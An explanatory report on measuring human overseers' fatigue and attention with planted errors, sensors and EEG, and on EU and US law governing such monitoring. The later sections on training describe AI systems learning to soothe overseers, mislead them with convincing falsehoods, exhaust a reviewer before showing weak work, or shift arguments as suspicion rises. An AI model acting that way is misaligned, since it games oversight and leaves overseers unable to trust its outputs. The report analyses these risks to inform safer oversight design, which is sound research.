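Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed far more data in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, which covered 1,482 screeners and 642,035 images with a fictitious threat. Performance declined slightly over a session even at low loads, and more steeply at high loads. As the session went on, screeners spent less time on images where they missed the threat, but about as long as before on images where they found it. Without planted threats, an employer could not see this pattern, because nobody would know which approvals were mistakes.

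In both studies, detection depended much more on who was screening than on how long they had been screening. In the four-month study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, load, time of day and date combined. An employer can learn about lasting differences between people from past results. A sensor would be more useful for detecting changes within the same person, but these were smaller. Differences between one screener's sessions accounted for 3.4% of the variation, compared with 9.9% for differences between screeners, and some of the 3.4% may have come from differences in the bags. However, these screeners worked for an hour at most and could stop early if they felt tired, so someone who reviews AI output all day may vary more.

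### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. An overseer who misses them could take a break, switch to other work or retrain. Airports have long used a version of this idea, called threat image projection, and have used it widely enough to show how well it works.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million fictitious threats. The system aimed to put a fictitious threat in 2.9% of bags. To test whether the scores predicted how well screeners detect real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who scored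 one standard deviation higher on the fictitious threats had 46% higher odds of finding a smuggled item. For a screener with a 79% chance of finding it, that would raise the chance to about 85%.

It takes many planted threats to get a dependable score. Psychologists measure this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. They usually want at least 0.7, or 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person. If a test has reliability r₁ and someone makes it *k* times as long, its new reliability is

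r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

In the first six months of the data, scores based on 93 planted threats per screener had a reliability of 0.7. Doubling the number of threats to 186 would raise the reliability to 0.82. By the last six months, the average screener was catching more than 90% of the threats, and it took 189 per screener to reach 0.7, because scores no longer distinguish people clearly when nearly everyone does well.

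Suppose an overseer reviews 50 AI outputs a day and 3% of them contain a planted error. She needs about 67 working days to see 100 planted errors. Her results could show over those three months that she is less careful than a colleague, but not that she stopped reading this afternoon. A single miss is weak evidence of degraded judgement, although Mitchell and colleagues call missed canaries (planted errors) direct evidence of it. Someone who catches 90% of planted errors on a good day still misses one in ten.

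A planted error should also resemble a real one. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with fictitious threats and judged about a third of them unrealistic in some way, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. This may be one reason screeners in the four-year study found more of the fictitious threats than of the smuggled items. Similarly, an error that a tester writes into a contract summary may be easier to spot than one the AI makes itself. Testers could reuse real mistakes that other reviewers had caught, but this would leave out the mistakes that nobody catches.

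Planted errors alone also can't show how well an overseer tells flawed outputs from sound ones, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. The test needs to include outputs known to be correct. Airports have trouble measuring this too, since screeners often stop bags for good reasons other than weapons, such as a large bottle of liquid.

Planting errors may improve oversight as well as measure it, because people are bad at finding things they almost never see. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, a study of millions of searches in the smartphone game Airport Scanner, reports that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Planted errors make errors less rare, but they may help overseers less with kinds of error that no tester thought to plant.

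### Asking the overseer, or testing her reactions

It is easy to ask an overseer how sure she is, but her answer can mislead. The coders in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were usually confident about the silent defects they missed, and AI advice made the fact-checkers in Sun and colleagues' experiment more confident without making them clearly more accurate. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that people's confidence may not match their performance. They suggest using planted errors to compare how often people rely on an AI with how often it is right.

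Confidence ratings could still be useful. When coders missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 3 or lower out of 5 in nine of 43 ratings (21%). If they gave such low ratings to only 10% of the sound code they approved, a low rating would roughly double the odds that the code was flawed. An employer could then have those approvals reviewed again. To find out whether this works, researchers need to report confidence in correct approvals as well as mistaken ones.

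Questions about trust are less promising. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people who made decisions with AI advice. It argues that trust ratings don't show whether people accept the right advice and reject the wrong. Someone may trust a system because it agrees with her, or distrust one that her job requires her to use.

A short reaction test is an alternative to questions and sensors for detecting tiredness. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance* (Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, 2024), a three-minute version of the psychomotor vigilance test predicted changes in baggage-screening performance during a simulated night shift. In *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test* (Mollicone, Kan and colleagues, 2023), air ambulance crews took the test themselves at different points in their duty periods. The threshold for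 failure was 12 errors, counting both slow responses and false starts.

### A sensor can predict errors and still add nothing

A fatigue sensor can predict missed errors without adding anything to what the time already tells an employer. Suppose overseers miss 15% of errors in the first half of a shift and 30% in the second, whatever their sensor reading. The sensor gives a high reading for 20% of overseers in the first half and 80% in the second. If equal numbers of reviews happen in each half, overseers with a high reading miss 27% of errors and those with a low reading miss 18%. That difference arises only because high readings are more common in the second half, so the employer would do better to use the time.

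To test whether the signals add anything, researchers would first predict an overseer's errors from everything the employer already knows, such as her hours, review times, record on planted errors and stated confidence. They would then add the sensor readings and see whether the predictions improved for people and days not in the training data. No published study appears to have run this test with both behaviour and self-reports in the first set of predictions.

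A signal may correctly detect a state that does not affect the errors that matter. Riz à Porta and colleagues compared the shifts of 1,437 screeners and found no detectable difference in how many fictitious threats they caught at night. False alarms were only 0.31 percentage points more common at night than on a standard morning shift. Many of these screeners worked several similar shifts in a row, so they may have adapted to the hours. A drowsiness sensor that only identified the night workers would not have predicted more missed threats.

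*A Comparison of Self-Reports and Unobtrusive Multimodal Measures of Stress* (Mazza, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison an employer needs. The researchers randomly assigned 78 students to one of three stress levels in a simulated oil-rig disaster, where the students directed boats, helicopters and rig workers by mouse. Questionnaires predicted the assigned stress level better than sensors did. But heart and skin data, facial movements and mouse use each predicted the students' scores better than the questionnaires.

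This is evidence that self-reports can miss something relevant to performance. However, a computer can record mouse use without a wristband or camera, and a sensor that is more informative than a questionnaire may still add little to the mouse data. Mouse use may also partly measure the performance itself, since students scored points by clicking.

Pütz, Mertens and colleagues (2024), in *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, studied work closer to an overseer's. Fifty people watched 15 gauges and clicked a button when one reached its limit. After accounting for differences in difficulty between the nine-minute blocks, the researchers found that people responded faster in blocks where their pupils were wider and their heart rhythm varied more.

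Wide pupils here seem to have reflected effort that helped people do well, though they can also mean that a task is too demanding. An alarm triggered by wide pupils might therefore interrupt people when they were working best. The heart result is harder to explain, because effort usually makes the heartbeat less variable. The researchers also collected ratings of fatigue, engagement and effort, but they used these to interpret the signals and did not test whether the signals improved on them.

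EEG may sometimes reveal workload that people do not report. *How Neurophysiological Measures Can be Used to Enhance the Evaluation* reports on a test of new aids for air traffic controllers who run an airport tower remotely, in which an EEG index showed an increase in workload that the usual questionnaire did not. An expert had also judged that the workload had increased, so an experienced observer might have been enough for testing a new tool.

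### Ten deceptive outputs in a thousand

Even if a sensor adds information, its alarms will be harder to use when what it detects is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are deceptive. If a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct, as with rare overload.

This detector is eight times as likely to flag a deceptive output as an honest one (80% compared with 10%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of deception by eight. It turns odds of 10 to 990 into 80 to 990, which is still about 1 to 12. The same alarm is much more informative about a common state such as fatigue. In the table, fatigue is assumed to affect 100 of 1,000 review sessions in the daytime and 400 of 1,000 at night.

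| What the detector looks for | Cases per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive outputs | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Fatigue by day | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Fatigue at night | 400 | 320 | 60 | 84% |

For half of its deception alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only eight honest outputs, which would require a specificity of 99.2%.

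Even if only 7% of flagged outputs are deceptive, checking them could be worthwhile when a missed deception would do great harm. A second reviewer who checked the 107 flagged outputs would examine eight of the ten deceptive ones, while a random sample of 107 outputs would include about one. But she might miss some of the eight too, particularly if she had come to expect false alarms.

The larger problem is that no such detector exists for falsehoods the overseer has accepted. When Zhu and colleagues tried to use EEG to tell accepted falsehoods from accepted truths, their classifiers did little or no better than chance.

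If deception is rare, warnings based on hurried reviews or low confidence would also be less reliable. Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester already knows which outputs contain them, but they don't show which other outputs are deceptive.

### When a sensor might still help

Sensors have a clear advantage when any other check would interrupt the work. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026) points out that a controller can't spend several minutes on the reaction test while directing aircraft, because the test would take away the attention it is supposed to measure. Questions have a similar drawback. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes asking people whether their minds are wandering as useful in the laboratory but not in operational work.

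Like sensors, review software doesn't interrupt anyone, but it records little when the overseer has little to do. Someone who approves an agent's action every minute leaves 60 review times an hour, while someone who watches an agent run for an hour and intervenes only if it goes wrong may leave no record until she fails to intervene. A camera could at least show that she had closed her eyes or looked away. Sensors therefore seem most likely to add information when overseers mostly watch, and least likely when they make frequent decisions.

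A sensor might also give a warning before an error, whereas a missed planted error shows a problem only afterwards. There is still little evidence that sensors can give this early warning. Pütz and colleagues averaged pupil size and response times over the same nine-minute blocks, so their result doesn't show that pupils narrowed before responses slowed. In the study of night-shift workers that Abe described, eyelid measurements before a drive predicted long eye closures during it. An employer would need similar evidence that a reading taken before a review predicts which errors the overseer will miss.

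## What could be done with the signals, and does it improve oversight?

A warning that comes before an error is useful only if the response prevents the error. Suppose a sensor correctly detects that a contract reviewer is overloaded, and the software hides half of her queue. Her workload falls, but oversight gets worse if the hidden half includes an urgent request from an AI agent. Researchers therefore need to test the sensor and the response together, as a *closed loop* in which the reading changes the task and the changed task affects the next reading.

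### Simplifying a busy controller's screen

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used EEG to control when the radar screens of 12 student air traffic controllers were simplified. Each student first did three minutes of easy work and three of hard work, and the researchers trained a classifier on that student's theta and alpha activity. Whenever the classifier's output, averaged over 30 seconds, passed a threshold, the screen hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, showed only critical alerts and made collision warnings more conspicuous.

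Each student worked for 15 minutes with these aids available and 15 minutes without. The aids came on more often during hard work than easy work, as intended. With them, students were faster at routine actions such as passing an aircraft on to the next sector (p = 0.045). They also rated their workload lower, but not significantly (p = 0.068). None of the paper's seven comparisons would stay significant after a standard correction for multiple testing, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers measured how fast students worked but not how many mistakes they made.

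Even if the benefit is real, it may come from the aids themselves rather than from using EEG to time them. A less cluttered screen could be easier to use, so the aids might work as well if they were always on, or came on whenever the sector held more than a certain number of aircraft. To test this, researchers could give some students the same aids for the same amount of time, but at moments unrelated to their EEG.

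### Giving a bored controller more to do

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, studied the opposite problem. Fourteen professional controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport while automation did nearly everything. The level of automation stayed fixed in one 45-minute session, while in the other, software checked the controller's EEG every five minutes and handed back some of the work if vigilance had mostly been low.

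Controllers then had to accept aircraft and resolve conflicts themselves, and answer questions about the traffic. The screen also highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles since the controller last looked at it, which takes 30 seconds at 180 knots.

Between the first and last five minutes, the EEG vigilance score fell by 49.9% with fixed automation and by 21.4% with the adaptive system. Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner with the adaptive system.

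However, the EEG score was both the trigger and the main measure of success. Di Flumeri and colleagues had trained it to distinguish the start of a quiet session, when controllers answered two questions, from the end, when they only watched. A controller who starts clicking and answering questions again might well score higher without being any better at noticing a fault. The researchers did not measure performance, because the automation could run without any action from the controllers. They also acknowledge that they did not compare their system with one that handed back work at random times.

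### Prompting a pilot to look

Eye tracking allows a more specific response because it shows which information someone has neglected. Fortmann, Suck and colleagues designed a feedback system that uses it for the European cockpit project A-PiMod, described in *Developing a Feedback System to Augment Monitoring Performance of Aircraft Pilots*. They asked a pilot how important each display was in each phase of flight and how long it could go unchecked. In effect, the system multiplies a display's importance by the fraction of that time that has passed since the pilot last looked at it.

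During an approach, for example, the main flight display has an importance of 1.0 and a limit of 30 seconds, while the navigation display has an importance of 0.9 and a limit of 60 seconds. If the pilot has looked at neither for 30 seconds, the main display scores 1.0 and the navigation display 0.45. When a score gets too high, a tablet in the cockpit prompts the pilot to check that display.

All the limits came from one pilot, and they are not adjusted for experience or familiarity with the route. Fortmann and colleagues also found that eye tracking needed to be more reliable in dark cockpits, since bad measurements could cause unwanted prompts. They planned to test the system in a simulator by telling pilots to ignore certain displays. Such a test could show whether the system detects neglect, but not whether it helps pilots who neglect a display by accident.

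The test scenario was based on the crash of Eastern Airlines flight 401, whose crew were preoccupied with a faulty indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft's altitude alert did not prevent the crash, and another notification might not have either. A prompt to look also would not have helped the nine Boeing 747 pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing.

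### Wrong triggers, surprises and reliance

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Highlighting an unread clause takes only a moment of the reviewer's time. A ten-minute break takes away ten minutes of reviewing and may overload the colleagues who take over her queue. Hiding minor alerts is riskier, because the software may hide an important one by mistake.

A wrong diagnosis could be worse than a false alarm, because a system that mistook an overloaded overseer for a bored one would give her more work. Aricò and colleagues' system used theta activity at the front of the head and alpha activity further back, and responded to high workload by removing demands. Di Flumeri and colleagues' system used the same rhythms, among others, but responded to low vigilance by adding demands.

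People also can't easily predict changes that depend on their own brain activity. Unannounced autopilot mode changes confuse pilots, and a controller might likewise waste time looking for an aircraft the software has hidden.

The loop could also switch back and forth between screens. A simpler screen lowers the controller's workload, so the reading drops below the threshold, the full screen returns and the workload rises again. Aricò and colleagues averaged over 30 seconds partly to limit such switching, and Di Flumeri and colleagues allowed changes only every five minutes. Slower switching is less disruptive, but an overloaded controller waits longer for help.

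Finally, overseers may come to rely on the alarm. Neubauer and colleagues warn that autonomous systems can make people complacent, and this could also apply to a system that monitors the overseer. Suppose a reviewer is unfit to judge 10% of the time and an alarm catches 80% of those periods, so she is unfit without anyone noticing only 2% of the time. If she then stopped managing her own fatigue, she would have to be unfit more than half the time before the alarm missed more than the original 10%. Reliance is much more dangerous with a weak alarm, because if it caught only 40% of those periods, she would reach that point when unfit about 17% of the time.

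### Options for overseers of AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks and second reviews for people who supervise AI agents. Sensor readings could determine when these happen, but no experiment described here has tested a sensor-triggered response with people judging AI output.

| Response to a poor reading | Closest evidence | With AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or rotate the reviewer | Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, without requiring sensors | Proposal |
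| Slow the flow or simplify the screen | Aricò and colleagues: faster routine actions in simulated air traffic control | Proposal |
| Give a passive reviewer more to do | Di Flumeri and colleagues: higher EEG vigilance, performance not measured | Proposal |
| Point out what she has not looked at | Fortmann and colleagues: a cockpit design | Proposal |
| Ask for a second opinion | Mitchell and colleagues suggest it for consequential actions | Proposal |
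| Give her judgement less weight in training | Studies linking reading behaviour to agreement between reviewers | Proposal |

Giving a reviewer a break helps only if the AI agent also stops, because otherwise nobody is overseeing it. A second opinion from a colleague is safer in this respect, but may catch fewer errors than expected. Suppose a tired reviewer misses 40 of 100 flawed outputs and a fresh colleague normally misses 20%. If their mistakes were independent, the colleague would catch 32 of the 40. But the 40 probably include the most convincing errors, so the colleague is likely to catch fewer.

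An employer should also compare each sensor-triggered response with giving the same help to everyone. In Lu and colleagues' phishing experiment, a brief reminder improved judgements without any sensor. There is little reason to limit a cheap, harmless measure to people whose sensor readings are poor. Sensors could be more useful for deciding who gets expensive help, such as a second expert.

### Giving less weight to a tired reviewer

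Many developers train language models on human judgements. People compare two answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. If it gives the answers scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that someone prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When a reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers the first is 73%. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model learns the wrong preferences from mistaken judgements, so it might help to give less weight to judgements from tired or overloaded reviewers.

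Suppose alert reviewers are wrong in 10% of comparisons and tired ones in 30%. If their mistakes are independent, the best way to combine their votes is to give each a weight of

w = ln((1 − e) / e)

where *e* is the reviewer's error rate. An alert reviewer gets a weight of 2.20 and a tired one 0.85, so one alert reviewer outvotes two tired ones.

A fatigue sensor cannot supply these error rates, so the developer would have to measure them for each kind of task, for instance by planting errors. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a convincing falsehood can mislead all three reviewers.

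Giving less weight to judgements made under strain could also discard useful ones. If difficult comparisons strain reviewers, the model will learn least about the difficult cases. Asking someone else to judge the same comparison would avoid this but cost more.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) suggests flagging judgements that people make after reading abnormally fast. The study's 300 participants compared blurred chatbot answers, which they revealed by moving the mouse. People who reread a section were more likely to agree with others, while those who went back and forth between the two answers were less likely to.

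But people who agreed with each other also read slightly faster than those who disagreed, at 315 milliseconds per word versus 338. Extremely fast readers may still be careless, but giving slower readers more weight would have favoured the judgements that others disputed. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since reviewers can agree on a wrong answer.

Reviewers' judgments could also be weighted by their confidence. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) links confidence to how people look at generated images. However, a confident reviewer may still be wrong.

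### Training a model on people's gaze

Models can also learn from these signals. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added gaze data to a reward model. Its accuracy at predicting people's preferences rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on one dataset and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another.

However, they used separate software to predict from the text how long a typical reader would look at each word, rather than tracking the eyes of the people who made the judgements. These predictions depend only on the text, so they contain no information about the actual reviewer's condition, such as whether she was alert or exhausted.

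*Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) used similar predictions to train language models. A reward model normally gives one score to a whole answer, without showing which words contributed to it. One of the paper's methods gives a larger share of the score to words that people would probably look at for longer. In one test, training levelled off sooner, after about 22 steps instead of 41, but the final quality was similar.

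*EyeMulator* (2025) instead uses eye-tracking data from 27 programmers to teach models which parts of a program people pay attention to.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements of 59 online workers, and their gaze through webcams, as the workers chatted with language models about topics they had picked. In 695 tasks, the workers compared answers from two models.

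The researchers tested how well different signals predicted these preferences. They then used the predictions to train eight small language models, and had another AI rate the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training.

| Information used | Accuracy at predicting preferences | Average gain in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse movements and text length | 63% | 0.35 |
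| Gaze and text length | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, gaze and text length | 64% | 0.19 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data slightly improved the predictions but roughly halved the gain from training. Chang and colleagues suggest that the predictor had learned from noise in the gaze data. On this evidence, a developer who already records mouse movements would not benefit from adding a webcam to track gaze.

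The accuracy figures for mouse and gaze are probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the data on which they later tested the predictor. When they used every measurement instead, accuracy was 61%.

The signals worked because people tended to read more of the answers they liked. But the researchers offered topics participants were unlikely to know well, so participants would often not have recognised a false answer. A model trained on such data learns to write answers that people want to finish, whether or not they are true.

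### Training on the brain's response to mistakes

The brain's response to someone else's mistake can also serve as a reward signal. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), people watched software learn to play games while researchers recorded their EEG. A classifier trained on responses to one game could be used for others, and the feedback helped the software learn faster.

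Later work has applied the idea to robots. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) and *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) both argue that earlier systems wasted information by reducing the EEG to a yes-or-no result. They also note that many of those systems had to be calibrated for each user.

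This kind of training can work even if the classifier is often wrong. Suppose a robot loses a point whenever the classifier reports an error, which it does after 70% of wrong moves and 20% of right ones. The robot then loses an average of 0.7 points for a wrong move and 0.2 for a right one, so with enough practice it will learn to prefer right moves.

The same method would fail for falsehoods that a reader doesn't notice. Suppose an AI that writes summaries loses 0.7 points for each falsehood the reader recognises and 0.2 for each true statement. If the reader's brain responds to a missed falsehood as it does to a truth, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' results, the AI also loses 0.2 points for a missed falsehood. Training would then discourage only the falsehoods she notices. If convincing falsehoods are easier to produce than correct answers, the AI may learn to produce more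 of them.

### Rewarding an AI for calm overseers

Rewarding an AI when its overseers show low stress, low workload and little suspicion could teach it to soothe them instead of being correct. A developer might do this if they took those readings as signs that the AI was working well. The AI could learn to sound more confident, leave out awkward details or avoid raising doubts. It would not need any intention to deceive, because training would reinforce whatever kept the readings low.

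Ordinary human feedback carries a similar risk. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human feedback can make models more convincing when they are wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a feedback loop when people supervise AI agents. Tired overseers approve plans they have hardly read, and the developer treats those approvals as successes. The agent then learns to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes overseers even less careful. Rewarding calm could speed this up, because the agent would be rewarded for keeping overseers unconcerned as well as for getting their approval. This is still a prediction, since none of the gaze and EEG experiments above rewarded a model for keeping people calm.

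Overseers may be calmer because the AI's writing has become clearer, which lowers workload, or because it has merely become more soothing, and the readings alone can't show which. Suppose overseers used to reject 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones, and after the AI is retrained they reject 50% and 5%. They raise fewer objections and may well feel less strain. Their d′, which measures how well they tell good work from bad, has hardly changed, from about 1.7 to 1.6. But they now approve half of the flawed outputs instead of a fifth. To detect this, the developer needs outputs whose correctness is already known.

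Another option is to use the signals only to help the overseer, not to train the AI. A fatigue reading could then trigger a break without affecting the AI's reward. This removes the AI's direct incentive to soothe the overseer, but not its incentive to win approval from tired people. Giving less weight to tired overseers' approvals would reduce that incentive, but it would bring the signals back into training. If their rejections also counted for less, an AI could benefit from exhausting an overseer before showing her its worst work. Measuring her condition before each output appears would stop that output from affecting how much her judgment of it counts, though earlier outputs could still have tired her.

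The developer should also keep the readings out of the AI's view. An AI that could see an overseer's suspicion rising might change its argument mid-conversation, even if nobody had trained it to. Hiding the readings prevents this, but it does not stop an AI from learning to soothe overseers if the readings still determine its reward.

The signals could influence the AI even with both precautions. If a developer tests several versions of an AI and releases the one that causes the fewest overload alarms, that choice favours soothing versions much as a reward would. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires, for instance by becoming more confident or easier to skim. They also argue that developers should check overseers' approvals against independent measures of oversight quality before using those approvals for training. They have not tested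 either proposal.

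## May employers record such signals, and will overseers accept it?

An employer who monitors a contract reviewer with a fatigue camera or an EEG headset collects information about her body as well as her work. In the European Union, whether this is legal depends largely on what the software infers. The AI Act lets employers use a camera to detect drowsiness, but it usually forbids them to infer boredom from the same images.

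### What the EU's ban covers

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, which covers most of the sensors that researchers have tried on overseers. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* count eye tracking, heartbeats, EEG and typing rhythm as biometric, but not the words a person writes. Software may also record that a reviewer frowned, as long as it doesn't infer that she is unhappy. The guidelines cite the review by Barrett and colleagues, who doubted that such inferences are reliable.

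Fatigue falls outside the ban because the Act treats it as a physical state, like pain. One of its recitals gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents.

The European Commission reads the safety exception narrowly, as covering threats to life and health but not theft or fraud. Under this reading, employers may not monitor stress generally or look for burnout. They may measure stress or poor concentration where it creates a specific danger, such as when someone handles dangerous chemicals, but may not use the data to judge the person's performance. A hospital might be able to use the exception for a radiologist, because missing a bleed endangers a patient, but a law firm probably could not use it for a reviewer who might miss a notice period.

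Even then, the employer must ask whether a less intrusive method would work. A hospital that had never tried the obvious ones, such as tracking review times or planting errors, would struggle to justify an EEG cap.

### Drowsiness, workload, confusion and suspicion

The table applies these rules to an ordinary office in the EU, where mistakes do not endanger anyone's life or health.

| What the system infers | Likely position | Main uncertainty |
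|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Outside the ban | Whether the system also infers an emotion, such as boredom |
| Workload | Unclear | Whether mental effort counts as an emotion |
| Confusion | Probably banned | Whether confusion is an emotion or a state of knowledge |
| Suspicion | Probably banned | Whether a belief about someone's motives is an emotion |

Workload is the hardest case. The guidelines treat stress as part of the ban but do not discuss workload. An employer could argue that a workload index measures effort, just as a fatigue camera measures tiredness. But heart rate and skin conductance respond to both effort and stress, and calling a stress detector a workload index would not make it legal.

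The European Commission would let a school track students' gaze during an online exam to catch cheating, but not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. By analogy, an employer could probably point out that a reviewer had never looked at a contract's ninth clause, but scoring her attentiveness would be riskier. The gaze record may also be more useful than a score, as the unviewed warnings in the air traffic experiment suggest.

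The Act's examples of emotions include surprise and amusement but not confusion. But the list is illustrative, and the Commission wants a broad reading. The Commission also says that employers can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, which could matter for sensors meant to detect trust or suspicion.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's ban on emotion recognition covers inferring intentions. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission applies the ban to both, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that the ban is narrower than the definition. The answer could decide whether an employer may use a sensor that predicts that an overseer is about to reject an output. It would not settle whether an employer may use one that detects suspicion, because an overseer's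 suspicion concerns someone else's intentions.

Whether employers may use emotion recognition for training is also disputed. The guidelines allow it for personal training if the results don't reach human resources staff or affect the working relationship. An employer might want to use this exception to teach overseers to notice their own reactions. But *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that the Act itself contains no such exception. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

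### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the wording of the emotion ban and the definition of emotion recognition did not change. The new bans concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

The dates for high-risk systems have changed. The rules for uses listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

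Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover, for example because it serves a safety purpose, is on the high-risk list. An employer can use such a system now, although most of the safeguards for high-risk systems won't apply for another year. The employer must already tell people that they are subject to emotion recognition.

Under the EU AI Act, fatigue detection isn't emotion recognition, but it could still be high-risk depending on how an employer uses it. Annex III covers AI that evaluates workers' performance or behaviour, or allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A camera that only warns a tired reviewer might fall outside this category, but it might be included if it also sends her queue to a colleague.

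Software without sensors can raise the same issue. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would exempt a tool that looks for unusual patterns in officials' finished decisions, as long as it doesn't evaluate the officials. A tool that compared recruiters' decisions with past patterns and also evaluated their personal characteristics would lose the exemption, because that would be profiling. An employer who combined an overseer's rejection rate with a fatigue score could face the same objection.

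The Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to measure that bias from an overseer's bodily signals. Training, a well-designed screen and feedback on planted errors could help to meet the requirement. They would be easier to justify than a sensor, because nobody has shown that sensor readings make overseers rely on AI more appropriately.

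### Health, biometric and neural data

An employer who complies with the AI Act must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, as data that allows or confirms someone's identification, so a record of eyelid closure may not qualify. It could still be health data, which has similar protection, if it suggests a sleep disorder. This risk is clearer with a heart monitor, which may record an irregular heartbeat that the employer was not looking for.

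Consent is a weak basis for collecting such data. The European Commission notes that emotion recognition at work will require consent under data-protection law, but European privacy regulators say employees can rarely consent freely because they may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer may therefore need another legal basis, such as a specific duty under employment law, and must follow national rules on consulting workers. Countries and collective agreements can set stricter rules than the AI Act.

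In November 2025, the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as part of a package to reduce companies' compliance costs. The July 2026 regulation did not amend the GDPR.

People who rate AI answers through online labour platforms may have stronger protection than office staff. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to implement the Platform Work Directive, which bars platforms' automated systems from processing data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". That phrase seems broad enough to include confusion and suspicion, and perhaps workload.

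The United States has no comparable federal ban, and state laws differ in which signals and people they protect. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before they collect certain identifiers, including scans of the iris or face geometry. The law could cover a fatigue camera that maps a reviewer's face, but probably not a heart monitor. Illinois employers may make signing the release a condition of employment, and European regulators would not consider such consent freely given.

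California added neural data to its privacy law in 2025. The law covers employees of larger businesses and defines neural data as measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system, excluding anything inferred from non-neural information. EEG clearly qualifies. Skin conductance is less certain because it measures nerve activity only indirectly, through sweat. The law gives workers rights over the data but doesn't ban employers from collecting it.

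Colorado also protects neural data, but its general privacy law excludes people acting as employees. A separate Colorado rule on biometric identifiers, in force since July 2025, covers employees. It lets employers require consent for a few purposes, including workplace safety.

### How monitored workers respond

Most research on workers' reactions concerns ordinary electronic monitoring, such as software that records calls or keystrokes. In 2022, Ravid and colleagues pooled data from 94 samples, totalling more than 23,000 people. Monitoring was almost uncorrelated with performance (−0.01) and had a small positive correlation with stress (0.11). Workers viewed monitoring more favourably when it was more transparent and less invasive. Physiological sensors are more invasive than most of the systems in these studies, so their effect on stress could be larger.

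The European Commission warns that continuous monitoring with wearables may increase stress at work. This is a particular problem for sensors meant to measure strain. If a reviewer's heart beats faster because she knows her manager can see her heart rate, the monitor records stress it helped to cause.

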